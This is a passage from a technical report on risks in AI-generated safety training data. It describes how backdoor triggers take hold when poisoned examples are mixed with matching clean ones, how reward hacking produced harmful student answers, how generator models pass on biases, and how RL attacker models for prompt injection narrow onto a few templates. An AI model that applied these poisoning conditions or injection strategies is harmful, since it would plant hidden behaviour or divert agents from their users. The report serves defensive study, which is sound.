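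### Birds, reward hacking and handwritten digits

The effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. In a second experiment, the answers were bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). Michael was given names that are now obsolete, while James and Alice were given names still in use. Earlier work had found that training on the obsolete names could make GPT-4.1 write like someone from the 19th century on all sorts of subjects. The researchers used 600 poisoned examples and up to 20,000 clean ones.

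The third experiment involved *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a test without doing the task properly. For example, if the score for a definition depends on its share of technical terms, the model just lists technical terms. The poisoned examples paired such answers with a trigger, a standing instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples paired the original model's answers to similar tasks with an ordinary instruction to be helpful.

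The last experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They tested whether the patch would also make the network misread these other digits, which it had never seen with the patch. The clean examples were 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch.

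| Behaviour measured | Poison without clean examples | With clean examples | With clean examples, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers (Qwen) | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona (Qwen) | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Harmful answers after reward hacking (Qwen) | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Other digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The persona figures are too high because the judge model counted answers too leniently. A person checked 220 answers from a Gemma student that the judge had counted as showing the persona, and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5% of them. Most of the others contained scattered old-fashioned phrases, but these also appeared only when the prompt mentioned Michael, so the trigger does have an effect.

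The reward-hacking result matters most for safety, because the students' harmful answers went well beyond the cheating in the training data. One student told a worried relative that swallowed button batteries are safe. Every training set had 970 examples, and only 194 were poisoned in the mixture that led to harmful answers 15.7% of the time. That rate was higher than the rate from training on 970 poisoned examples alone. The reward-hacking effect is also the smallest of the four. The original model gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time, and the researchers ran each setting three times and reported the worst of five checkpoints from each run. Reporting the worst checkpoint raised the rate only slightly, to 5.4% for students trained on clean examples alone.

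The digit experiment shows the effect of the clean examples most clearly. Without them, the network also misread 83.5% of *unpatched* images of 0 to 4 as 7, because it had learned to label these digits 7 with or without the patch. The clean images corrected that, and the network then relied on the patch instead, even on digits that had never carried it in training.

### What the effect needs

The poisoned prompts must share a feature that the clean ones lack. When the researchers removed the names from all the number prompts, German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had exceeded 90%.

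The clean examples must also resemble the poisoned ones. Replacing all the clean number lists with everyday instructions from Alpaca reduced the rate of German answers to 0%. Replacing half of them lowered it only from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the Alpaca answers. In the reward-hacking experiment, Alpaca alone was similar enough to the poisoned examples to have some effect, with 9.7% harmful answers, but a set of maths problems had no effect.

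The backdoor also requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen did not learn it from 400 poisoned lists, began to answer Michael in German at about 500, and did so 70% of the time at 1,500. The minimum depended on batch size, the number of examples a model processes in each training step. The backdoor appeared only when a batch contained roughly one poisoned example on average, and with 500 poisoned lists, smaller batches prevented it entirely.

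Finally, the poison must be too weak to work on its own. A Gemma student learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 poisoned lists alone. In another experiment, 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice made Qwen harmful on their own. Adding a trigger and clean data removed the harmful answers from ordinary prompts, but on prompts with the trigger they persisted or became slightly more common.

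### Why contrast matters

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small statistical model. Let t be the amount of the trait that a model attaches to the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and let g be the amount it attaches to the trigger. A poisoned example contains both and shows the full trait, so t + g should equal 1. A clean example contains only the task and shows no trait, so t should equal 0. *Ridge regression* finds the values that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

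n_p · (1 − t − g)² + n_c · t² + a · t² + c · g²

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and a and c set the penalties. The model assumes that c is much larger than a. The task is a strong feature because it shapes the whole request and the answer, while the trigger is only a name. Weights connected to a strong feature need to change only a little to produce a given effect, so the penalty is small.

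With poisoned examples alone, any contributions from the task and the trigger that add up to 1 fit the data equally well. The penalty therefore determines the split, and nearly all of the trait goes to the task. Clean examples show the task without the trait, so this split fits them poorly.

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to t and g are both zero, which gives

n_p · (1 − t − g) = (a + n_c) · t = c · g

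So t equals c · g / (a + n_c), and the part of the trait that the model doesn't learn, 1 − t − g, equals c · g / n_p. These two parts and g add up to 1, and therefore

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

The table uses a = 1 and c = 10.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Attached to task (t) | Attached to trigger (g) | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 83.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
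| 10 | 99 | 4.8% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 100 | 99 | 8.3% | 83.3% | 8.3% |

An everyday question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so only g affects the answer. Using ten times as much poison barely changes g, while adding 99 clean examples multiplies it by nearly six. Because of the term c/n_p, a minimum amount of poison is still necessary. With ten poisoned examples, g can't exceed 50%, no matter how many clean examples a developer adds.

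The full version replaces n_c with q · n_c, where q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones. Unrelated data, such as Alpaca in the German experiment, has a q of 0 and no effect.

Measurements of two students' internal activity agree with this account. The German instruction shifts the original model's internal activity in a particular direction. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, all prompts produced a small shift in that direction, somewhat larger when the prompt included the name Michael. In a student trained on the mixture, prompts with Michael produced a large shift, and prompts with other names produced almost none.

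But the regression gets several things wrong. It predicts that poison alone never works, although 50,000 poisoned lists were enough for Gemma. If the clean lists match the poisoned ones perfectly, it puts the peak at 50% poison, but the observed peak was at 30% to 35%. It also predicts that more of both kinds of data always strengthens the backdoor. In an experiment with number lists from a harmful teacher, about 4,700 poisoned and 95,300 clean lists led to harmful answers 70% of the time, while 150,000 of each led to harmful answers 26% of the time. Clarke and colleagues call the regression a simplified hypothesis.

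### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

The instruction in the reward-hacking experiment is an example of *inoculation prompting*. Developers can use this method when training data teaches something unwanted along with something useful. They add an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leave it out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to always speak Spanish. When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that this happens because a model that already misbehaves when asked to has little left to learn about misbehaving. In their experiments,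 requests that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training were usually better at preventing the model from learning it.

In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the method reduced harmful behaviour from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. It can also block a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know. Tan and colleagues trained a model on data that contained insecure code only when a trigger was present, and used an instruction that said the model was malicious if the user's message contained an unusual token. After training, the trigger had little effect when the instruction was absent.

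However, the unwanted behaviour may return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a GPT-4.1 model trained on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It called itself Hitler 31% of the time when given questions in the training format. Seven of ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time. But restoring the training instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, and an instruction with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back in some models.

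Homeopathic learning also complicates inoculation, which is meant to tie bad behaviour to an instruction that users will never give. If the bad examples include the instruction and similar good ones don't, the good examples strengthen that tie. Under the instruction, 15.7% of answers were harmful after training on the mixture, compared with 6.7% after training on the inoculated data alone, so a developer who tested only the inoculated data would underestimate the effect. A different instruction that shared some of the wording but didn't mention cheating led to 9.5% harmful answers, compared with 5.0% in the original model.

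*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) measures a backdoor's strength as the change the suspected trigger causes in the trained model's behaviour, minus the change it causes in the original model's. The reward-hacking backdoor's strength is 11.2 percentage points by this measure, because the trained model gave 15.7% harmful answers with the trigger and 4.5% without it, while the original model gave 4.3% in both cases.

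Varying the instruction might avoid creating a trigger, but *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* found that using thousands of rewordings often brought back the unwanted behaviour on ordinary prompts along with the useful one. In some of its experiments, a fixed but irrelevant sentence also suppressed behaviour. Part of inoculation's apparent success therefore comes from tying everything the model learned to a fixed piece of text that the tests leave out.

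The same contrast can also help a developer. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used the inoculation instruction only on examples that showed the bad behaviour or might do so. They paired a small set of clean examples with varied ordinary instructions and repeated those examples until they made up a quarter of training. Across six experiments, this reduced the bad behaviour on ordinary prompts more than inoculating every example did. Sorting mistakes mattered mostly when bad examples were placed under ordinary instructions, which brought the behaviour back.

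Dymkiewicz and colleagues also found a way to weaken the trigger itself. They replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation instruction with clean ones, and the bad behaviour under that instruction fell roughly in proportion. Likewise, in the regression, g is halved if half of the examples that contain the trigger show no trait, because the average amount of the trait to explain is halved.

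### Could this happen with adversarial training data?

Data that pairs attacks with safe replies could easily meet the conditions. This is an inference, because none of these studies trained a model on such data.

Attacks from one generator often have a recognisable format. Google's rewritten injections, for example, all appeared inside retrieved content and probably shared many phrases. A developer who wants the target model to keep handling ordinary email would also add conversations with the same tools and requests but no attack. Closely matching clean examples like these strengthened the effect most. If the numbers from small models also apply to larger ones, a few hundred to a few thousand poisoned examples would be enough.

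Suppose the generator also writes the safe replies and has a bad habit, such as a political slant. The contrast between attacked and ordinary emails is meant to teach the target model to be cautious only when it sees an attack. It could also teach the model to show the slant only when an email looks like an attack, in which case tests on ordinary prompts would miss it.

This also weakens the case for dilution as a defence. Clean data from a trusted source should still help against a preference that affects every prompt. But if all the poisoned prompts share a feature, adding similar clean ones may hide the problem or even create it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard test questions were harmful, but 22.3% were harmful when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code.

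The evidence for homeopathic learning comes from an 8-billion-parameter model, a 4-billion-parameter model and a tiny image classifier, all trained on data built for the experiments. Most of the experiments used the name Michael as the trigger and trained only a small LoRA adapter. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's weights instead, the German backdoor appeared in all nine runs but later vanished in six. Larger models may need less help from clean data, or may not show the effect at all.

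Even so, the German experiment shows that testing each source of data separately can miss a backdoor. A student trained on only the poisoned lists or only the clean lists behaves normally, but a student trained on both has a backdoor. A developer who wants to know what a generator's data will do has to train a trial model on the actual mixture, then test it on prompts that contain features found only in the generator's part.

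Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that reveal which model wrote an example before mixing data from several sources, though they haven't tested this. The results on weakening a trigger also suggest having a trusted model write the safe replies to a random half of the generator's attacks. Any trigger in the attacks would then appear with both clean and poisoned answers, and the developer wouldn't need to know the trigger.

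## Biases and blind spots inherited from the generator

A generator's data can mislead the target model even if nobody has tampered with the generator. When the generator generates attacks, it also determines who the attackers are, which language they write in and what they want. The target model may then learn to treat these details as signs of danger.

Suppose a generator writes 5,000 attacks and 5,000 harmless requests to train an attack detector, and it unnecessarily includes a few words of Portuguese in many of the attacks.

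| | With Portuguese | Without Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless requests | 50 | 4,950 |

Portuguese appears in 20% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless requests. A detector that learns these frequencies will multiply the odds of an attack by 20 when a request contains Portuguese. An innocent request to reset a password might have other wording that suggests a 10% chance of an attack (odds of 1 to 9). A Portuguese greeting raises the odds to 20 to 9, a 69% chance, so a detector that flags anything above 50% will flag the request. Without the greeting, the chance would be about 8%.

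Suppose 8% of everyone's harmless requests look this suspicious, and another 1% look bad enough for the detector to flag them in any language. The false alarm rate is 9% for people who write some Portuguese and 1% for everyone else. If the Portuguese writers make up 2% of users, the overall rate is 1.16%, so a developer who checks only the total will overlook the problem. Conversely, if a language appears mostly in the harmless examples, the detector is more likely to miss real attacks in that language.

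Existing safety filters make errors like these. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators on five English dialects. One filter's false alarm rate on harmless prompts was 28.29 percentage points higher for Chicano English than for standard American English. Typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount didn't have the same effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone can't explain the gap.

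Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, tested hate-speech detectors on text written by language models. Google's Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people, but it also flagged 508 harmless ones, including one whose speaker was glad to be gay. The researchers blame the thresholds they had chosen to get the best overall score. The study did not trace the errors to generated training data, so it illustrates this kind of failure but does not show how often a generator causes it.

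### Skews that nobody asked for

Generated data can be badly skewed without anyone noticing. In 2023, Yu and colleagues found regional bias in data that ChatGPT wrote from simple prompts. *Privasis* (Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used language models to invent 1.4 million documents full of private details, similar to the conversations about passport numbers in Google's Gemini pipeline. All the first names came from a US government register, yet 95% of the invented people weren't American. South Asian was the most common ethnicity, and 59% of the people were women. Age, income class and blood type were evenly spread because the researchers' program picked them at random.

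The models may not be responsible for all of this. American parents use a wider variety of names for girls than for boys, which could account for the extra women. Such a dataset also has no single correct share of women. A skew is most dangerous when it differs between the attacks and the harmless examples, as it did with Portuguese.

*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how training on biased data affects a model. The researchers mixed real biographies with biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B, which made up 5% to 50% of the total. They trained the same model on 3,600 examples and asked it to identify people's professions. Accuracy rose for men's biographies and fell for women's at every share of generated data.

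When the prompts gave no hint of gender, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions. This condition still led to the largest disparities in the trained model's hiring recommendations. A developer couldn't have predicted which group would lose out by counting the men and women in the data.

The result for one model also doesn't predict the result for another. Li, Chen and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 biographies with biased ones and trained GPT-4o-mini on the resulting set. The salaries it recommended rose for women and fell for men. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini's earlier training in fairness had made it overcorrect. When they repeated the process with Llama over several rounds, the gap between men and women widened, and eventually accuracy fell for men too.

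Their tests of cultural bias are closer to adversarial training, since the trained models had to detect abuse. When biased answers made up 10% or 20% of the data, the models mostly improved at tasks such as general hate-speech detection but got worse at detecting misogyny and homophobia. A developer who tested only general hate-speech detection would have concluded that the generated data helped.

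### Social bias in harmless-looking stories

The link between the data and the bias can also be invisible, as with the hidden preferences described earlier. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) made several teacher models mildly misaligned by training them on about 6,000 pieces of dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then told each teacher to treat a stereotype as fact, for example that poor people are lazy, and had it write stories or computer code. A keyword filter and a judge model removed anything that referred to the stereotyped group. Ordinary, safety-trained student models then learned from what was left.

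The test questions came from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. They describe a situation without enough information to say, for instance, which of two people committed a crime, so the right answer is always "unknown". The score is

bias score = b · (1 − accuracy) · 100

where b measures how strongly the model's answers favour the stereotype. The table shows the average change in a Llama student's score after three passes through a set of stories.

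| Teacher | Told to assume the stereotype? | Change in bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | +0.9 |
| Ordinary | Yes | −3.4 |
| Misaligned | No | +4.7 |
| Misaligned | Yes | +21.6 |

The instruction had a large effect only when the teacher was misaligned. For faults that nobody planted, the third row is the relevant one. A teacher can become misaligned by accident, and here its stories made the student slightly more biased without any instruction about a group. But this is one student model, and the increase is less than a quarter of the one in the last row. (Cho and colleagues' headline averages are higher, at up to 25.2 points, because they use each student's worst result from any stage of training.)

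The amount of bias passed on also depended on the type of data and the choice of models. Code passed on less bias than stories, and maths solutions passed on almost none. Stories from a Llama teacher raised a Mistral student's score by 6.6 points and lowered an OLMo student's score by 2.7 points. Stories from a Mistral teacher raised a Mistral student's score by 19.3 points.

The students' share of biased answers to open questions also rose, by 26 to 62 percentage points for three of the stereotypes but by only 2 to 5 points when the teacher's bias was a flattering opposite, such as that poor people are hard-working. The data probably strengthens prejudices the student already learned from human writing much more easily than it creates new ones.

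Cho and colleagues report that the students' general abilities changed by at most 0.12 percentage points, so ability tests wouldn't reveal the problem. But these figures are probably fractions, not percentage points. One reported change is 0.03 points on GSM8K, which is less than the 0.08 points that each of the test's 1,319 questions is worth. If the figures are fractions, the students lost up to 12 points on one of the tests, which would be a fairly obvious warning sign.

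The researchers also tried to detect the bias before training. For each prompt q and answer r, they asked the teacher's original model how much more likely the answer becomes when a sentence s states the stereotype:

w = log p(r | q, s) − log p(r | q)

They averaged w over the dataset and did the same for 20 innocuous sentences with the same grammar, such as ones about volcanoes or glaciers. They flagged the dataset if the stereotype's average was more than three standard deviations above the mean for the innocuous sentences. This method flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 clean ones. It caught all six datasets with a stereotype about Muslims but only one of six with a stereotype about men as leaders.

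The method takes little compute, but the developer must already suspect a particular bias and be able to run the right model. When a model from another family scored clean data, the scores reached 6.15 standard deviations. A developer who rents the generator usually can't run this check.

### Attacks that the generator refuses to write

A generator with safety training may also refuse to write some of the attacks, so the target model is never trained on them. Ordinary data mostly avoids this problem.

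To train hate-speech detectors, *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the same 155,380 requests to voice an invented character's opinion of a social group. Claude 3 Haiku produced usable text for 12.3% of the requests and Llama 3.1 8B for 99.2%. A panel of judge models labelled 4.3% of Claude's usable texts and 18.7% of Llama's as hateful. Claude therefore supplied about 820 hateful examples and Llama about 28,800.

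The gap can grow when a company updates its model. In the original HateBench study, GPT-4 wrote 312 hateful texts. When Becker and colleagues repeated the procedure, the version of GPT-4 then available wrote none in 1,836 attempts, and two newer OpenAI models also wrote none. A small Mistral model wrote 1,253. A team that reruns an old pipeline with an updated generator could lose a whole category of examples.

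Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, measured how narrow the remaining data can be. They had GPT-4o write abusive comments for online discussions and calculated the *entropy* of the types of abuse, which is zero if every comment is of the same type and rises as the types become more evenly mixed. GPT-4o's comments scored 0.267, which means that more than 90% were of one type. Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.278 on the same task. Giving GPT-4o invented user profiles raised its score to 1.860. (The report returns to such profiles later.)

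GPT-4o's comments without profiles also contained only 152 different words, compared with 2,152 with profiles. The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-4o seems to have written hardly any usable comments without profiles. The 152 words made up 36.7% of the total, so the set without profiles was only about 414 words long, and any text that short has a small vocabulary.

Gaps can also occur in the answers. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a pipeline that tries to produce a checked refusal for every harmful prompt. Prompts for which it fails drop out of the training data. These are the prompts the model handles worst, so the target model gets no practice where it most needs it. The paper tries pairing each of these prompts with a general refusal from another example. This fills the gap, but the model sees the same stock replies many times. The paper also warns that too few harmless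 examples on a subject can teach a model to refuse the whole subject.

An overly obedient generator can leave a dataset with too few refusals. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, had this problem because an early Mistral model answered so many harmful questions. To compensate, the team added 5,200 refusals and redirections written by a Gemma model.

Developers can also avoid refusals by using an "uncensored" model, one without the usual safety training, as *UniGuard* (2026) did. They then have to store and control the harmful material it produces. It is also unclear how well such a model represents real attackers. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compared 184 real posts from the forum 4chan with versions rewritten by uncensored models, and found no significant difference in how other models responded. But a rewrite keeps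 the subject and target of the original post, so the comparison doesn't show what an uncensored model would write about by itself.

### Judges that share the generator's preferences

Developers often have another model label generated examples or choose the best ones, and that model's errors go into the training data. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), three language models classified sentences that were identical except for the group they insulted. All three missed hate more often when the target was women, by 1.6 to 8.3 percentage points, and showed no clear gap for any other group. A detector trained on such labels would learn to classify some hostility towards women as acceptable.

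Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, have similar weaknesses. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models agreed with human preferences 4% less often on African American Language than on mainstream American English.

A judge model's check on generated data is less useful if the judge is related to the generator. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one Mistral student on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o and another on 30,000 from Gemini 1.5. Both teachers then judged the two students against each other, and each tended to favour its own student.

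If a student wins a share w of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and a share v when the other teacher is, its advantage is

w / ((w + v)/2) − 1

The *preference leakage score* is the average advantage of the two students. If each student won 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other teacher, the score would be 24%, close to the measured 23.6%. The next table shows how the score fell as the judge became less closely related to the generator.

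| Relationship between judge and generator | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, different model | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

The effect depends on the pair of models, and was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as maths problems, so Google's mechanical test of whether an injection worked should be safe from it. The effect is more likely to distort a judge's decision about whether a refusal is tactful or a summary is good enough.

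The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier could tell three students apart 82.4% of the time. The students' writing clearly retained some of the teacher's style. After another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises a fair objection to some research on this subject. A judge may choose its own wrong answer to a hard question because it can't tell which answer is right. The paper proposes checking whether the judge is equally likely to choose a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. The objection applies less to Li, Sun and colleagues' comparison, because both judges saw the same pairs of answers and tended to prefer opposite ones.

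Becker and colleagues may have encountered the problem. They couldn't afford to label all their new texts by hand, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini label them. OpenAI's own hate-speech detector then ranked first on every measure, although a different detector had done best on the original, human-labelled texts. The researchers think the shared OpenAI origin is the likely reason, but the texts had changed as well as the labels, which could also explain the new ranking.

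Using several models as judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had six models vote on whether each text was hateful, and counted it as hateful if at least four agreed that it was. On posts that people had labelled, the judges were right 77% of the time on average. If their mistakes had been independent, the vote would have been right more than 90% of the time. It was right 82.6% of the time, less than one point better than the best single judge. The judges evidently shared many mistakes, though in some of these cases the human label may have been wrong or debatable. Four of the six judges had also been among the eight generators, so they were judging some of their own texts.

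Li, Sun and colleagues tested five ways to correct a judge's bias toward students trained on its own model family's output, using answers that people had already compared. They measured the difference between how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred such a student and how often it wrongly preferred the competitor. Without correction, the gap was 17.8 percentage points. New instructions, paraphrasing and automatic calibration each slightly widened it, and asking the judge to reason step by step reduced it only to 15.6. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3, but a developer has to set those examples aside and repeat the adjustment for each new judge.

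### Balancing the data

The simplest remedy for a skew is to balance the attacks with harmless examples that share their features. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) used 74 models to write attacks for training a detector and paired each attack with a harmless text that resembles it on the surface. In the Portuguese example, such pairs would give 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests, all containing Portuguese. Portuguese would then no longer be evidence of an attack, and the extra false alarms would disappear.

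Zhang and colleagues balanced their data by group, with up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts about each of 34 groups. They tested a small Qwen model on the 12 groups it handled worst, using the F1 score, which falls when a model misses hateful texts or flags harmless ones. The average F1 score was 28.1% before training, 55.6% after training on about 2,000 examples for the group being tested, and 79.9% after training on the full set. However, the full set was over 30 times larger, so covering more groups can't explain all of the further gain.

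Using more generators also helped. With 10,000 examples about five groups, moving from one generator to eight raised the average F1 score of another detector by 3.9 points. The researchers report a larger gain of 10.2 points from covering more groups, but judging by their figures, they seem to have compared 2,000 examples with 10,000. When the number of examples from one generator was held at 10,000, going from five groups to 34 raised the score by only 2.3 points.

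This was fairly cheap. Writing the 791,283 texts took about $120 in fees and 40 hours on a graphics processor, and labelling them took about 80 hours and further fees. Knowing what to balance is harder. Zhang and colleagues started from an existing list of 34 groups, and a skew in dialect or subject matter could remain within each group.

Li, Chen and colleagues tried three remedies that don't require new examples. They put a warning of possible bias before the generated text, replaced words that identify a group with a blank, or added a penalty during training that pulled the model's internal representations of real and generated text closer together. Each worked only in some conditions. The warning did best on simple classification, and blanking out words did best when generated text was only 5% of the data. Blanking also hides whom a message is about, which is often necessary information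 for detecting hate speech.

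## Attacker models that repeat a few attacks

The narrowest sets of generated attacks use only one or two *attack strategies*. A strategy is a method that many differently worded inputs can share, such as disguising the attacker's request as part of the user's task. Reinforcement learning makes such narrow sets more likely because it rewards the attacker model for each success, even when the model keeps using the same strategy.

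### An attacker that settled on two templates

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) met this problem while building a defence against indirect prompt injection (*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*). They trained a small Qwen3 agent on attacks from fixed templates and from RL-Hammer, an existing method that trains an attacker by reinforcement learning. For each successful attack, they rewrote the agent's response so that it ignored the injection and finished the user's task. They tested the agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads messages, makes payments and plans travel while exposed to injected instructions meant to divert it.

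RL-Hammer's attacks concentrated on two templates. The table shows how training on them changed the agent.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of five held-out families | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Attack success, one of those families (InjecAgent) | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| Attack success, search that adapts to the agent | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| User tasks finished under attack | 44.5% | 40.8% |
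| User tasks finished without an attack | 61.9% | 49.5% |

He and colleagues conclude that this training did not improve robustness against held-out strategies, even though average attack success fell by 13.7 points in the first row. The whole drop could have come from attacks the agent had trained against, because two of the five held-out families have the same names as the two templates that RL-Hammer converged on. If training had stopped every attack from those two families and changed nothing else, the average would have been 19.4%, almost exactly the measured figure.

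A more successful attacker can produce worse training data. In *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same team, an attacker called PISmith succeeded 68.75% of the time during training, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer. But the strongest of three unseen attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the agent trained on PISmith's attacks, and 27.5% of the time against the agent trained on RL-Hammer's. A developer who chose the attacker with the higher success rate would therefore have trained the weaker agent. Both figures would fit a test of 40 cases, which would make the gap eight cases.

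### Why rewarding success narrows the output

Suppose an attacker uses strategy A for half of its attacks and strategy B for the other half. A works 60% of the time and B works 40% of the time, so a defender needs practice against both. If each new version of the attacker learns only from the previous version's successes, then

new share of A = 0.6 · A / (0.6 · A + 0.4 · B)

where A and B are the old shares. A's share rises to 60% after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. B works as well as ever but has almost disappeared from the training data.

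A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has a similar effect. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same goal. Each success scores 1 and each failure scores 0, and training raises or lowers the probability of each attack according to

(score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of 16 attacks succeed, each success gets an adjustment of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The four successes may be rewordings of one strategy, and one of the failures may be a clumsy first attempt at a new one. Training then makes the rewordings more likely and the new strategy less likely, even if a better version of it would have worked. When all 16 succeed, every adjustment is zero, so training doesn't push the attacker to try other strategies.

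Many methods add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which slows this down. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the formula for the best possible attacker under such a penalty:

probability of an attack ∝ original probability · exp(success rate / β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model used A and B equally often, a β of 0.05 leaves A with 98% of the attacks, and a β of 0.5 leaves it with 60%. But a penalty as strong as 0.5 also preserves many attacks that rarely work. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) instead trains the attacker to produce attacks in proportion to their reward. In this example, A would settle at 60% and B at 40%, however long training lasted.

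In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the point in training when attacks start to become less diverse. In each round, a Qwen attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a small Phi-4 model defended. Tava measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks for the same request. Training the defender too delayed the loss of diversity but did not prevent it. After 12 rounds, diversity was 89.1% of its initial value when the defender was also trained and 49.6% when the defender stayed fixed.

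From the first round on, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures. An attacker that follows the reward will therefore move towards a small group of similar attacks. Tava attributes the narrowing to rewarding only success. This is plausible, but each version of the experiment ran only once, and all of them used the same reward. Some of the measured narrowing came from changes in attack length.

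### Rewarding strategies that earlier attacks don't explain

Developers can reward an attacker model for variety as well as success, but the model can earn a reward for varied wording by rephrasing sentences or inserting irrelevant text. *PIPETTE*, by He and colleagues, makes this criticism of the variety measures in RL-Hammer and PISmith. Its own method, RETA, compares strategies instead.

First, a language model describes how an attack presents the attacker's task to the agent. An embedding model turns this description into a vector x. *Dictionary learning* then finds a small set of basic strategies, 32 in this case, that can be combined to approximate every description collected so far:

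x ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂

The vectors v represent the basic strategies, and the weights z show how much of each an attack uses. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, so most end up at zero. An attack that mixes two known strategies therefore has two main weights and doesn't count as a new strategy.

For each new attack, a judge model reads descriptions of the basic strategies with the largest weights. It scores from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack. The novelty reward is

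1 − (score − 1) / 4

which is 0 for a fully explained attack and 1 for an unexplained one. An attack can earn this reward even if it fails, so RETA gives more weight to success. Every 50 training steps, RETA rebuilds the dictionary and includes any successful attacks that scored 1 or 2. A new strategy thus loses its novelty reward soon after the attacker finds it, and the attacker has to look for another.

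He and colleagues tested the novelty reward by running the attacker with and without it. They trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase and tested it against a held-out attack.

| Measure | Without novelty reward, first and last phase | With novelty reward, first and last phase |
|---|---|---|
| How well known strategies explain the attacks (0 to 1) | 0.797 → 0.860 | 0.777 → 0.659 |
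| Success of the held-out attack | 20% → 25% | 50% → 20% |

The reward clearly moved the attacker away from known strategies, but its benefit to the defender is less clear. The fall from 50% to 20% looks large because the first phase went so badly, and the other run reached 20% in its first phase.

The full method also requires the defending agent to reason at each step about whether its next action follows from the user's request. The agent earns rewards for that reasoning, for ignoring the injection and for finishing the user's task. He and colleagues then tested it against six adaptive attacks, which revise their injections after seeing what the agent does. The table compares RETA with MetaSecAlign, an existing defence trained on hand-designed injections, which had the lowest average among the earlier defences they tested.

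| Defence | Qwen3 average | Qwen3 worst attack | Llama 3.1 average | Llama 3.1 worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 57.5% | 14.2% | 35.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 12.5% | 25.0% | 5.00% | 20.0% |
| RETA | 2.92% | 7.5% | 3.75% | 5.0% |

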